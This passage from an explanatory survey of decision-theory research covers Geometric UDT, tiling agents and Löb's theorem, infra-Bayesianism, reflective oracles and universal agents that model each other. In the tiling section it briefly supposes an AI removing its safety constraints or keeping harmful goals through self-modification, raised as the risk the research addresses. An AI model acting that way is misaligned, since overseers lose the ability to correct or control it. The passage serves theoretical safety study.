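| Find out, then make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows in every case, even when the AI has conclusive evidence that humans value puppies. Geometric UDT avoids this in three steps:

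1. Divide the prior into hypotheses. Here there are two, one for puppies and one for rainbows.
2. Take as the fallback the policy that an ordinary updating agent would follow. Here it is to find out and make what humans value, which is worth 90 under the first hypothesis and 100 under the second.
3. Choose the policy with the largest product of gains over the fallback:

(EU₁(*f*) − EU₁(*f*₀)) × (EU₂(*f*) − EU₂(*f*₀)) × …

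EU₁(*f*) is the expected utility of policy *f* if the first hypothesis is true, and *f*₀ is the fallback. This is Nash's rule, with hypotheses in place of people and the fallback as the disagreement point.

In the example, nothing beats the fallback under both hypotheses, because more puppies always mean fewer rainbows. The AI therefore finds out what humans value and makes that.

Changing the figures shows how the hypotheses can trade. Suppose puppies are worth 40 in the world where humans value puppies and 80 in the world where humans value rainbows, perhaps because the second world has better grass. Rainbows are worth 100 in both.

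| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows (ordinary UDT) | 0 | 200 | 100 | −4,000 |
| Make what humans value (fallback) | 40 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Make what humans do not value | 80 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Best bargain (Geometric UDT) | 60 | 125 | 92.5 | 500 |

Under the best bargain, the AI makes only rainbows if humans value puppies. If they value rainbows, it devotes three quarters of the universe to puppies and the rest to rainbows. This satisfies both hypotheses better than the fallback does. But humans who value puppies get none, and have to be content with the puppies the AI would have made if humans had valued rainbows. That is acceptable only if the designers have correctly judged how nosy human values are.

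Demski points out that ordinary UDT would also recommend the chosen policy under a different prior, which he calls the "fair" prior to distinguish it from the agent's honest one. The fair prior gives puppies a probability of five ninths instead of one half. At that probability, puppies and rainbows are worth the same in the world with better grass, so ordinary UDT allows making both. An agent that uses the fair prior throughout therefore satisfies the independence axiom, which Garrabrant had been prepared to give up.

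### Should the AI just make rainbows?

Cousin_it thought ordinary UDT was right about nosy values. If people care equally about both worlds, it doesn't matter which one they are in, and the AI should make whatever takes fewer resources.

Demski agreed that this would be right if human preferences were half for puppies and half for rainbows. But the designers' 50% may express doubt about what people truly value. If that is puppies, a universe of rainbows is a catastrophe the AI could have avoided. Cousin_it replied that the distinction makes no difference once both hypotheses are nosy. Demski tried several replies and in one draft seemed to see cousin_it's point. In the end he argued that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values without knowing what those values are.

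That is true compared with the fallback, since Geometric UDT never does worse than the fallback under any hypothesis, but it is false compared with ordinary UDT. In Demski's example, if humans value rainbows, ordinary UDT gives them 200 and Geometric UDT gives them 100. Like insurance, Geometric UDT guarantees at least 90 in exchange for giving up the chance of 200 and lowering the average from 100 to 95. Someone who trusts the 50% figure and wants the highest expected value has no reason to accept this. The case for Geometric UDT is better if nobody can justify any particular probability for what humans value, a defence Demski mentioned but said he was not making.

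Another commenter suggested telling the AI to care only about the world it is in. That would solve the problem by ruling out nosy values, but Demski doesn't want to rule them out, because human values may well be nosy.

### How should one divide the prior?

Some gaps in the formula are easy to fill. A commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the example with better grass, an AI that made nothing would lose 40 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other, scoring 4,000 against the best bargain's 500. The rule therefore has to exclude any policy worse than the fallback under at least one hypothesis.

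Opposed hypotheses are a harder problem. If the prior contains a hypothesis about human values and its exact opposite, any gain under one is a loss under the other. If a policy helped under every other hypothesis but made no difference under these two, its product of gains would still be zero, no better than the fallback. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy improves on the fallback, and Demski expects this to be common when machine learning supplies the hypotheses. He suggests requiring gains only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one, but he doesn't say how to choose it. This is a serious gap because the theory is meant for agents with broad priors.

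The result also depends on how the designers divide the prior. Suppose they split the puppy hypothesis into two that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Its gain then counts twice in the product, and the share of puppies in the best bargain rises from 75% to 83%. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis based on its probability. In Nash bargaining, this is usually done by raising each gain to the power of its weight, so that the two halves together count as much as the original.

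Weights don't help with the counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the fallback is to refuse Omega, because an ordinary agent refuses after seeing tails. Paying would gain $10,000 under heads but lose $100 under tails, so the rule excludes it. If "Omega is honest and the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 on average and the agent pays. Lizard World causes a similar problem because the lizards already reward the fallback. Paying Omega would lose value under the lizard hypothesis, so a Geometric UDT agent on Earth refuses, as an ordinary UDT agent does. Demski does not work through either case in the post.

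An agent that uses the formula is therefore fully updateless only about uncertainty inside a hypothesis. Between hypotheses, it behaves like an ordinary updating agent, except where both hypotheses can gain from a trade. Someone still has to decide which uncertainties belong inside a hypothesis, which is very close to Demski's 2024 question about which kinds of uncertainty an agent should be updateless about.

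### Does anything follow for bargaining between agents?

Little follows directly for bargaining between real agents, because the parties to this bargain are hypotheses inside one agent. Real agents can make threats, lie about what they want, and change the disagreement point by preparing to harm each other. Appel had tried to remove that last weakness from Nash's rule. A hypothesis can't do any of these things, and its disagreement point is the policy an updating agent would follow.

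The formula could make an agent easier to exploit. In the game of Chicken described by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, suppose Alice treats the ordinary driver as one hypothesis and the crazy driver as another. An updating agent gives way when it sees a car coming straight at it, so the fallback is worth −1 under both. Compared with the fallback, never giving way would gain 1 under the first hypothesis but lose 9 under the second. Because of that loss, the formula excludes never giving way even if only one driver in a million is crazy. Alice then always gives way, and every ordinary driver who can predict her goes straight. If she put both drivers in a single hypothesis, she would never give way whenever crazy drivers were rarer than one in ten.

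The closest practical use would be a single AI that serves several people. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a research plan from late 2024, Demski hoped to use bargaining theory to ensure that such an AI's choices were not catastrophic by any of those people's values. Replacing the hypotheses with people would be a natural way to attempt this, but, as Demski notes, people might misreport their values to get a better deal. He treats cooperation between several powerful AIs as a separate problem and proposes other tools for it, including Payor's lemma, a possible replacement for Löb's theorem in proofs that programs will cooperate.

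### Work since *Geometric UDT*

Demski has not published a revised formula. LessWrong's page on open-minded updatelessness, which he last edited in May 2026, lists only the three posts from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Much of his other work has examined when agents would preserve their own design. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies this for several versions of UDT.

Demski returned to the foundations of UDT in February 2026 with *Coherent Care*, an essay for friends who were not convinced by the theory. Some of them think that UDT and its rivals don't really disagree, because UDT is about which policy is best and the others are about which act is best. Demski answers that a decision problem should specify what happens when one puts a given decision procedure into it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if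 the agent would leave the small one after seeing the large one full. An agent that follows a theory recommending both boxes never finds the large one full and gets only what is in the small one, though taking both may look sensible to someone already facing two full boxes.

By this test, he argues, UDT does best on any problem where the agent's beliefs match the facts in a suitable way, but only if someone supplies it with the right prior. Causal and evidential decision theory may do best on fewer problems, but they need only the agent's current beliefs. Demski calls UDT's need for the right prior a real drawback. It seems especially serious to him when an agent's basic concepts change over time, as they may when humans and AIs have to learn to trust each other. One possible remedy he suggests is for the agent to keep its prior alongside its current beliefs, so that both could change. He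 describes this as a form of open-minded updatelessness, but does not say in the essay how the prior should change.

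## Can an updateless agent trust its successors?

Since leaving MIRI, Demski has mainly studied agents that can rewrite themselves or build other agents. He called this the tiling agents programme in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). A property tiles if an agent that has it would keep it through every change the agent chose to make. In 2025 he and two co-authors proved that, under assumptions no real system meets, an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

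Tiling allows an AI to change almost everything about itself and keep only what matters for safety. The hard part is trusting a successor that is too intelligent to predict in detail, because the agent then has to rely on general facts, such as what the successor wants. A safety property also rarely tiles alone. If an AI keeps its safeguards because of how it makes decisions, its successors have to make decisions that way too.

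Demski named two uses for such results. One is trust between AI systems, including between an AI and its own later versions. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers are in effect fighting it and must never give it that chance. The other is human trust in AI. People who build a very capable AI can't predict in detail what it will do, and they need to know under what conditions they would have no reason to regret how they built it. He later added AI trust in humans, which would mean that an AI was content to let people change it or switch it off.

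### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff first studied tiling in agents that act only on proofs. Yudkowsky announced their draft paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). Such an agent does something only if it can prove that doing it is safe. Suppose it wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same proof system. It might reason like this:

1. The successor will do something only if it has proved that doing it is safe.
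2. If our proof system proves that something is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second step because of Löb's theorem, which also made the program with the two banknotes go wrong. The theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if a proof system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, it can prove *S* itself.

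The proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*: "if *L* is provable, then *S* is true". Suppose *L* is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *S*. The system can already prove that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true, so *S* is true. The system can carry out all this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if *L* is provable, then *S* is true. That statement is *L*, so the system has proved *L*, and *S* follows.

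The agent can therefore prove the second step only for acts it can already prove safe, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle. It would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. If it could prove the step for every statement, it could prove false ones too, such as 1 + 1 = 3.

An agent can still trust a successor with a weaker proof system, as Yudkowsky noted in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). For example, if its designers gave it an extra axiom stating that everything the basic system proves is true, it could approve a successor that used the basic system. But the successor would lack the extra axiom, so it could not approve another like itself. Ten such axioms, each stating that everything the system below it proves is true, would allow only ten generations of successors.

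In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) revived an older way around the obstacle. The agent proves only that there will be proofs that its successor's acts are safe, which follows from the successor's rule without the second step. The agent itself never concludes that the acts are safe, but people who trust its proof system can.

Some people doubted that the obstacle mattered. One critic of MIRI's research pointed out that humans predict their own behaviour well enough despite Löb's theorem, and that programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program. These are good reasons to think that real AIs will find some way to trust their successors, but they don't show that the trust will be justified.

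### Probabilities instead of proofs

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for agents that reason with probabilities. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, a reasoner that could prove "if I think *S* is at least 90% likely, then *S* is true" could also prove *S*. The statement 1 + 1 = 3 is a counterexample. The reasoner can prove that it is false, so it gives the opposite statement a probability close to 1. It also knows that these two probabilities add up to 1, so it can prove that it considers 1 + 1 = 3 less than 90% likely. It can therefore prove "if I think 1 + 1 = 3 is at least 90% likely, then 1 + 1 = 3 is true", because the condition is false. But it can't prove that 1 + 1 = 3, so the probabilistic version is wrong.

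A proof system can't use this argument, because it can't prove that it will never prove both a statement and its opposite. The probabilistic reasoner avoids the problem only if its knowledge of its own probabilities is very slightly imprecise. Christiano and others at MIRI worked out how such a reasoner could exist in principle, but it isn't practical to compute.

Demski lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thought it better to establish that a system was safe overall than to demand a proof for every act. But abandoning that approach also means giving up Löb's theorem, which allowed two programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* explores whether a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma could replace the theorem in this role.

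MIRI focused heavily on the Löbian obstacle from about 2011 to 2016, but it became much less important after the invention of logical induction, according to the Alignment Forum's *Löb's theorem* page. Removing this obstacle to tiling was not enough to prove that any agent tiles. LessWrong's *tiling agents* list of posts includes two attempts by Appel in 2018, one of them titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". Eisenstat obtained a limited result for a decision theory based on logical induction. Nobody seems to have published a tiling theorem for UDT before the 2025 paper *Understanding Trust*.

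### Why an updateless agent has nothing to gain

Demski and colleagues consider an agent with a prior, a utility function and a policy that assigns an act to each possible observation. Its observations include its memory. Some of its acts are self-modifications, which force it to respond in a particular way in some other situation. Each self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self.

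They then assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour are equally good. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked another way, but not for running on one kind of processor instead of another. Some assumption like this is necessary because a world could otherwise punish agents for keeping their design.

The theorem for UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, has a short proof. Any policy that includes self-modification can be converted into one that doesn't by replacing each self-modification with its double and writing into the policy the responses that the self-modification would have forced. The new policy has the same outward behaviour, so it is equally good. A policy that includes self-modification can therefore never be better than every policy that doesn't.

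The counterfactual mugging shows why updatelessness matters here. Suppose the agent can, before Omega tosses the coin, rewrite itself to pay the $100 on tails.

| What the agent does | Value before the toss |
|---|---|
| Rewrites itself to pay | $4,950 |
| Leaves itself alone and pays | $4,950 |
| Leaves itself alone and refuses | $0 |

An agent that updates can't take the middle option, because it would refuse to pay once it saw tails, so it rewrites itself before the toss. A UDT agent can get the same sum just by paying. It judges the payment by the same probabilities before and after the toss, so its earlier self has no reason to constrain its later self.

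The first two rows are equal because the problem is fair. If Omega gave an extra dollar to agents whose circuits had actually changed, the UDT agent would rewrite itself to get $4,951. If Omega could see the soldering iron but not the circuits, the agent could get the extra dollar by pretending to rewrite itself. The theorem also allows the agent to rewrite itself when this is exactly as good as not doing so, which is a weaker guarantee than a safety engineer would want.

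### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

Demski and his co-authors found this theorem unsatisfying. UDT1.1 makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't already made. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had set a higher standard, the Vingean principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do.

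UDT1.0 fits this standard better because it chooses only its act in the current situation and can be uncertain about its acts in others. But it sometimes has good reason to rewrite itself. Like the agent that got stuck with $5 in the problem that led Dai to UDT1.1, it may press the worse of two buttons because it expects to press the same one next time. It could instead guarantee itself $10 by pressing the other button now and rewriting itself to press it again next time.

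One of the paper's theorems rules out such traps by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good. Under this assumption, UDT1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the paper calls this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

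The paper's best result has the agent reason about how it will decide. It allows only self-modifications that change the response to a single other situation and that don't force further self-modifications. Suppose an agent is considering whether to force itself today to do *b* tomorrow. The argument runs as follows:

1. Forcing itself to do *b* is worth the same as pretending to do so today and then doing *b* tomorrow anyway. This is a more detailed version of the fairness assumption.
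2. That is worth no more than the best pair of acts, one for today and one for tomorrow, in which today's act is not a self-modification. This follows from the meaning of "best".
3. The best pair is worth no more than doing the best thing today and then doing "whatever tomorrow's half of the best pair turns out to be". Here the agent must have faith in its own calculations.
4. Tomorrow's half of the best pair is also the act that looks best for tomorrow considered separately. This assumes that there is no trap like the one with the buttons.
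5. The agent knows that it uses UDT1.0, so it knows it will do whatever looks best tomorrow. The value in step 3 is therefore just the value of the best thing it can do today without modifying itself.

The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing itself to do *b*. This result meets the Vingean standard because the agent only needs to know how it will choose tomorrow, not which act it will choose.

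The argument depends heavily on the assumption in step 3. Suppose the agent values one particular chess move at 7, but values "whatever move I judge best" at only 6.5 because it isn't sure it will find the best one. It would then want to fix that move in advance. To rule this out, the assumption requires the agent to know how good its choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and his co-authors admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle.

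### The distance to real systems

The theorems use one set of probabilities and one utility function for every decision the agent makes. That may be reasonable for a program that reruns the same code a moment later, but it is much less reasonable for a successor that has learned from different data. The act that looks best to such a successor may not look best to the agent that built it, in which case step 5 fails.

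People who build an AI are even further from these conditions, because they don't share its prior and can't write down their own utility function. The paper acknowledges that human trust in AI is perhaps more important than trust between AIs, but none of its theorems covers it. Tiling could make a safe design last, but the theorems hold for any utility function, so an AI with harmful goals would have as little reason to change itself as one with good goals.

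The agent's self-modifications are also certain to work, and the agent knows for certain which decision procedure it follows. It can calculate exact expected utilities, including those of acts that depend on its own expectations. Agents that learn have a further problem, which is that they can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to themselves was good, because they never reach a point where they have seen all the consequences.

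Demski and his co-authors call their theorems sketches, and their claims about limited computing power are mostly conjecture. They want an agent to ignore its early, badly informed beliefs whenever it gains nothing by sticking to them. Their example is a counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses a coin, asks the agent for $10 on tails, and may pay it $100 on heads. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

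If the agent sees ten tails in a row, the chance of another tails is 11/12. If Omega's prediction concerns only what the agent would do after those ten tails, paying loses about 83 cents on average, so a UDT agent refuses. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen in the practice tosses, the agent pays regardless of what it saw. UDT therefore uses the evidence exactly when Omega's prediction does. The hope in the paper is that an agent could treat the results of its own calculations the same way.

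It isn't clear what would count as an observation for such an agent, because thinking changes its beliefs even without new evidence. One answer is to treat its complete list of beliefs as the observation, but a sentence stating that list is too long for a logical inductor to have assigned it a probability yet. Eisenstat proposed a way to extend the inductor's probabilities to these long sentences. His rules still allow an agent to be certain that its beliefs will never change, even though they do. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that a few more rules would be enough for a tiling theorem for UDT1.0.

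### Objections and later work

When Demski advertised for collaborators in November 2024, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He called it perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, but thought it was a long way from yielding non-obvious advice for developers. He could also imagine researchers completely solving the problem of limited computing power without learning much about when people should trust an AI.

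One reader suggested an easier target than a theory of unlimited self-improvement. Researchers could assume that an AI's learning algorithm stays fixed and study how capable the AI becomes within it. Demski answered that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement. Showing what the system would eventually settle into doesn't help either, because it would take too long to settle. The reader replied that a good enough guarantee would show that any such agents were too limited to matter. That is true, but nobody has one, and the reader thought humans were unlikely to solve this part of the problem within two decades.

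Four people joined Demski's project in spring 2025, and its weekly meetings have continued. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026), he describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of acts whose effects were certain. In the new one, the agent believes that any action has some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic because a physical machine can damage itself accidentally.

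Demski has since moved away from updatelessness in this work. On his mentor page for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, he says he has made the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority so that he can model something a little closer to what happens in leading AI companies. His new model has two logical inductors that update in the ordinary way, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. He asks when one should trust the other.

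This gives up the feature that the 2025 theorems depended on. An agent that updates still wants to bind its later self in the counterfactual mugging, so any tiling theorem for such agents must exclude such problems. But the two inductors can have different beliefs, as people and AIs do, which the earlier theorems did not allow.

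## Which other theories now address the same problems?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) assumes an agent that already knows how the world responds to each policy. Two other mathematical programmes study agents that have to learn this in a world that contains predictors or agents like themselves. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, replaces single probability distributions with sets of them. The other extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of a universally intelligent agent, to worlds that contain other such agents, using a tool that MIRI's researchers built in 2015.

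### Beliefs that leave some questions open

A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over a list of hypotheses and shifts it towards those that predict well. The usual proofs that this works require the true world to be on the list. An agent like Emmy, who is part of her world, can't have the true world on her list. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is too big to fit inside any of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 introduction by Brittany Gelb for the point that a Bayesian agent in this position can become confident of something false.

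An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave open whatever the agent cannot model. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones. It thinks the even-numbered digits come from tosses of a biased coin, and it has no idea what produces the odd-numbered ones. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the coin, whatever they imply about the odd digits. The agent can then learn about the coin without having to model the odd digits.

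The agent finds each policy's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then chooses the policy for which that minimum is highest. In one of Aryal and colleagues' examples, one lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown sets the exact probabilities before each pull. The agent pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It keeps doing so even if the first lever has been paying better, because whatever sets the probabilities may lower the first lever's to 0.3 once the agent switches.

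An agent could instead average over the set, which would bring back ordinary probabilities. When the interviewer suggested this in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy answered that there were several problems, including a technical one specific to infinite-dimensional spaces. The main argument for using the worst case is that it guarantees a minimum level of performance. If the true world fits one of the agent's partial hypotheses, a patient agent eventually does at least as well as the best policy is guaranteed to do under that hypothesis. The proof requires learnable hypotheses, which roughly means that no early mistake is irreparable.

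An agent that always considers the worst case can still act, even though a meteor could strike at any time. If a meteor would destroy everything whatever the agent did, all policies are about equally bad under that hypothesis, so it hardly affects the choice. It matters only if the agent can do something that takes little effort and would be worth doing before a meteor struck.

### Newcomb's problem with an infinite reward

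In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent need not assign a probability to the predictor's forecast. Its hypothesis contains one world in which the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only box B and another in which she foresaw that it would take both. Kosoy and Appel represent her reliability with what they call the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an infinite reward whenever its choice contradicts the forecast.

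| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes only box B** | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| **Takes both boxes** | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The infinite reward discourages the agent from defying the predictor, even though it looks like an incentive to do so. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent ignores the worlds in which the predictor is wrong and takes only box B.

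One reader objected that infra-Bayesianism is just evidential decision theory (EDT) with probability zero for any world in which the predictor errs. That is correct for Newcomb's problem, but the two theories give different answers in the counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent refuses to pay once it has seen tails. When an observation rules out a branch, an infra-Bayesian agent instead keeps a record of what its policy would have earned there and adds this to the value of what it can still do.

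Suppose the coin has landed tails. If Omega foresaw payment, the heads branch contributes 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 and paying costs 0.5 × $100 = $50, so paying is worth $4,950. Refusing is worth an infinite amount because it contradicts the forecast. If Omega foresaw refusal, the heads branch contributes nothing, so refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth an infinite amount. The worst case is therefore $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays, as a UDT agent would.

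The device works only if the agent can test the forecast. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, Omega forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. The agent can't rule out a world in which Omega forecast wrongly and left the large box empty, because it would never see the full box there and so could never contradict the forecast. Its worst case is then the $1,000 in the small box whatever it would do on seeing both boxes full, so it has no reason to prefer the better policy of taking only the large box. If Omega occasionally fills the large box by accident, the agent has a chance to contradict a wrong forecast, and the better policy is again worth about $1,000,000 in the worst case.

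The theory's main result about learning has the same limit. Ordinary reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error, can learn to take one box if the game repeats, but in some other repeated games with predictors they never reach the best possible reward. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it, as long as the predictions concern only situations that have some chance of arising. UDT, which needs the right prior from the start, has no comparable theorem.

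### What the first implementation shows

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy *α*, taking only the opaque box is worth 10*α* dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 10 × (1 − *α*), so taking one box is better when *α* is above 0.55. The program chose the better option at every accuracy they tried. But they had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and the experiment does not test the theorem.

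Another of their experiments tests the worst-case rule better. One of two levers gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7, and the other with a probability of 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, it had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were, but a Bayesian agent with the correct figure did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct figure. The worst-case rule therefore protects against a bad prior, but it can do much worse than a Bayesian agent whose prior is good.

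These were tiny problems, and the program can't yet handle decisions that take several steps. Kosoy has kept developing the theory in a form that other machine-learning researchers can use. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites a paper from the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory and her 2025 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which represents uncertainty that no amount of data removes as a game against an opponent.

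### Reflective oracles

Infra-Bayesian agents don't need a full model of the agents around them. Researchers working on universal agents instead study how agents could model each other completely, which is difficult even with unlimited computing power. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

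Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If the second predicts that the first will play heads, the second will play tails. But the first can predict that too, so it will play tails instead, and no pair of choices is stable. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither ever finishes.

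Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs that also consult it. A program asks whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would fail too, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that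 some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions without simulating other agents. Suppose it must choose between acts 0 and 1, with expected utilities *u*₀ and *u*₁ between 0 and 1. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1) ÷ 2, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. If *u*₀ is 0.8 and *u*₁ is 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes act 0. The utilities may depend on what other agents do, and those agents may be asking the oracle about this one.

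The agents in the paper follow causal decision theory (CDT), and when they play each other, they always play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they defect. Every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Chicken, for example, one oracle makes Alice swerve and another makes Bob swerve, so the choice of oracle determines in advance who swerves.

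### Universal agents that learn about each other

AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes, and plans for the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so the environments it considers don't include any that contain a second AIXI. Two AIXI agents may therefore never learn to predict each other.

This is a case of the grain of truth problem, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. They proved that players in a repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. Their example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until their opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is a strategy of the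 same type, such as starting to defect one round earlier, so both players' beliefs can be right.

In most larger sets of strategies, a player's best reply falls outside the set. Adding that reply gives the other player a new possibility to consider, which may change the other player's best reply, and that new reply then has to be added too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the set of all strategies that a program could follow with access to one shared reflective oracle. This set includes all computable strategies, as well as the best replies of players who are unsure which strategy in the set the others are using.

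They prove two main results about play:

- If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayesian players come as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium.
- If the players know neither the game nor that there are other players, they can still reach a point where each is almost certainly playing close to a best reply. For this they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting on it for a while, and then picking again.

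Thompson sampling is necessary in the second case because a purely Bayesian player may consider experimenting too dangerous and never find out that it is wrong. The 2016 conference paper *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* had already covered unknown games, but Wyeth and colleagues say that it did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had given reason to think such results impossible. They pointed out that if each payoff includes a tiny random amount, a player in Matching Pennies is never exactly indifferent between heads and tails. A rational player then has no reason to randomise, and a predictable player loses. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because they do not let payoffs vary by arbitrary amounts, and because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs just enough to make heads and tails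 exactly equal in value.

They also show that a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on its answers, though nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. The assumption that everyone uses the *same* oracle is more doubtful. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of a single mind. Without it, two agents would be like drivers with different ideas about who should swerve.

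### Agents that predict themselves

The players in Wyeth and colleagues' theorems treat their own choices as independent of everyone else's. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Most of them work at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will see. It also treats each action as evidence about which universe it is in. If it cooperates, it assigns a higher probability to universes in which similar agents cooperate.

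For example, suppose the agent is in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent assigns probability *r* to its opponent being an exact copy, and thinks any other opponent's choice is unrelated to its own. Cooperating gets it 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against anyone else, so it cooperates if *r* is above one half.

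Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory (EDT) because it offers new ways to reach cooperation, and because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. In a footnote, they set aside functional decision theory as hard to formalise in their setting. The drawback of EDT is that the agent still won't pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging.

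The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe don't have to be told that other agents resemble them. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents, because what the similar agents share only has to be described once. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore always includes some link between the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that some universal predictor can reason about programs that use that same predictor, which offers an alternative to reflective oracles.

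Their main result about play is that such agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium if each gives some probability to the universe it is really in. In this equilibrium, each agent does approximately what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. Under further conditions, those beliefs also match the agents' true similarities, and exact copies can then cooperate with each other.

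The word "subjective" matters because the agent's predictions become accurate for what actually happens but, as with Garrabrant's logical inductor, not necessarily for acts it never takes. An agent that wrongly expects its twin to defect when it cooperates might keep defecting and never discover the mistake.

### How much of this comes from MIRI?

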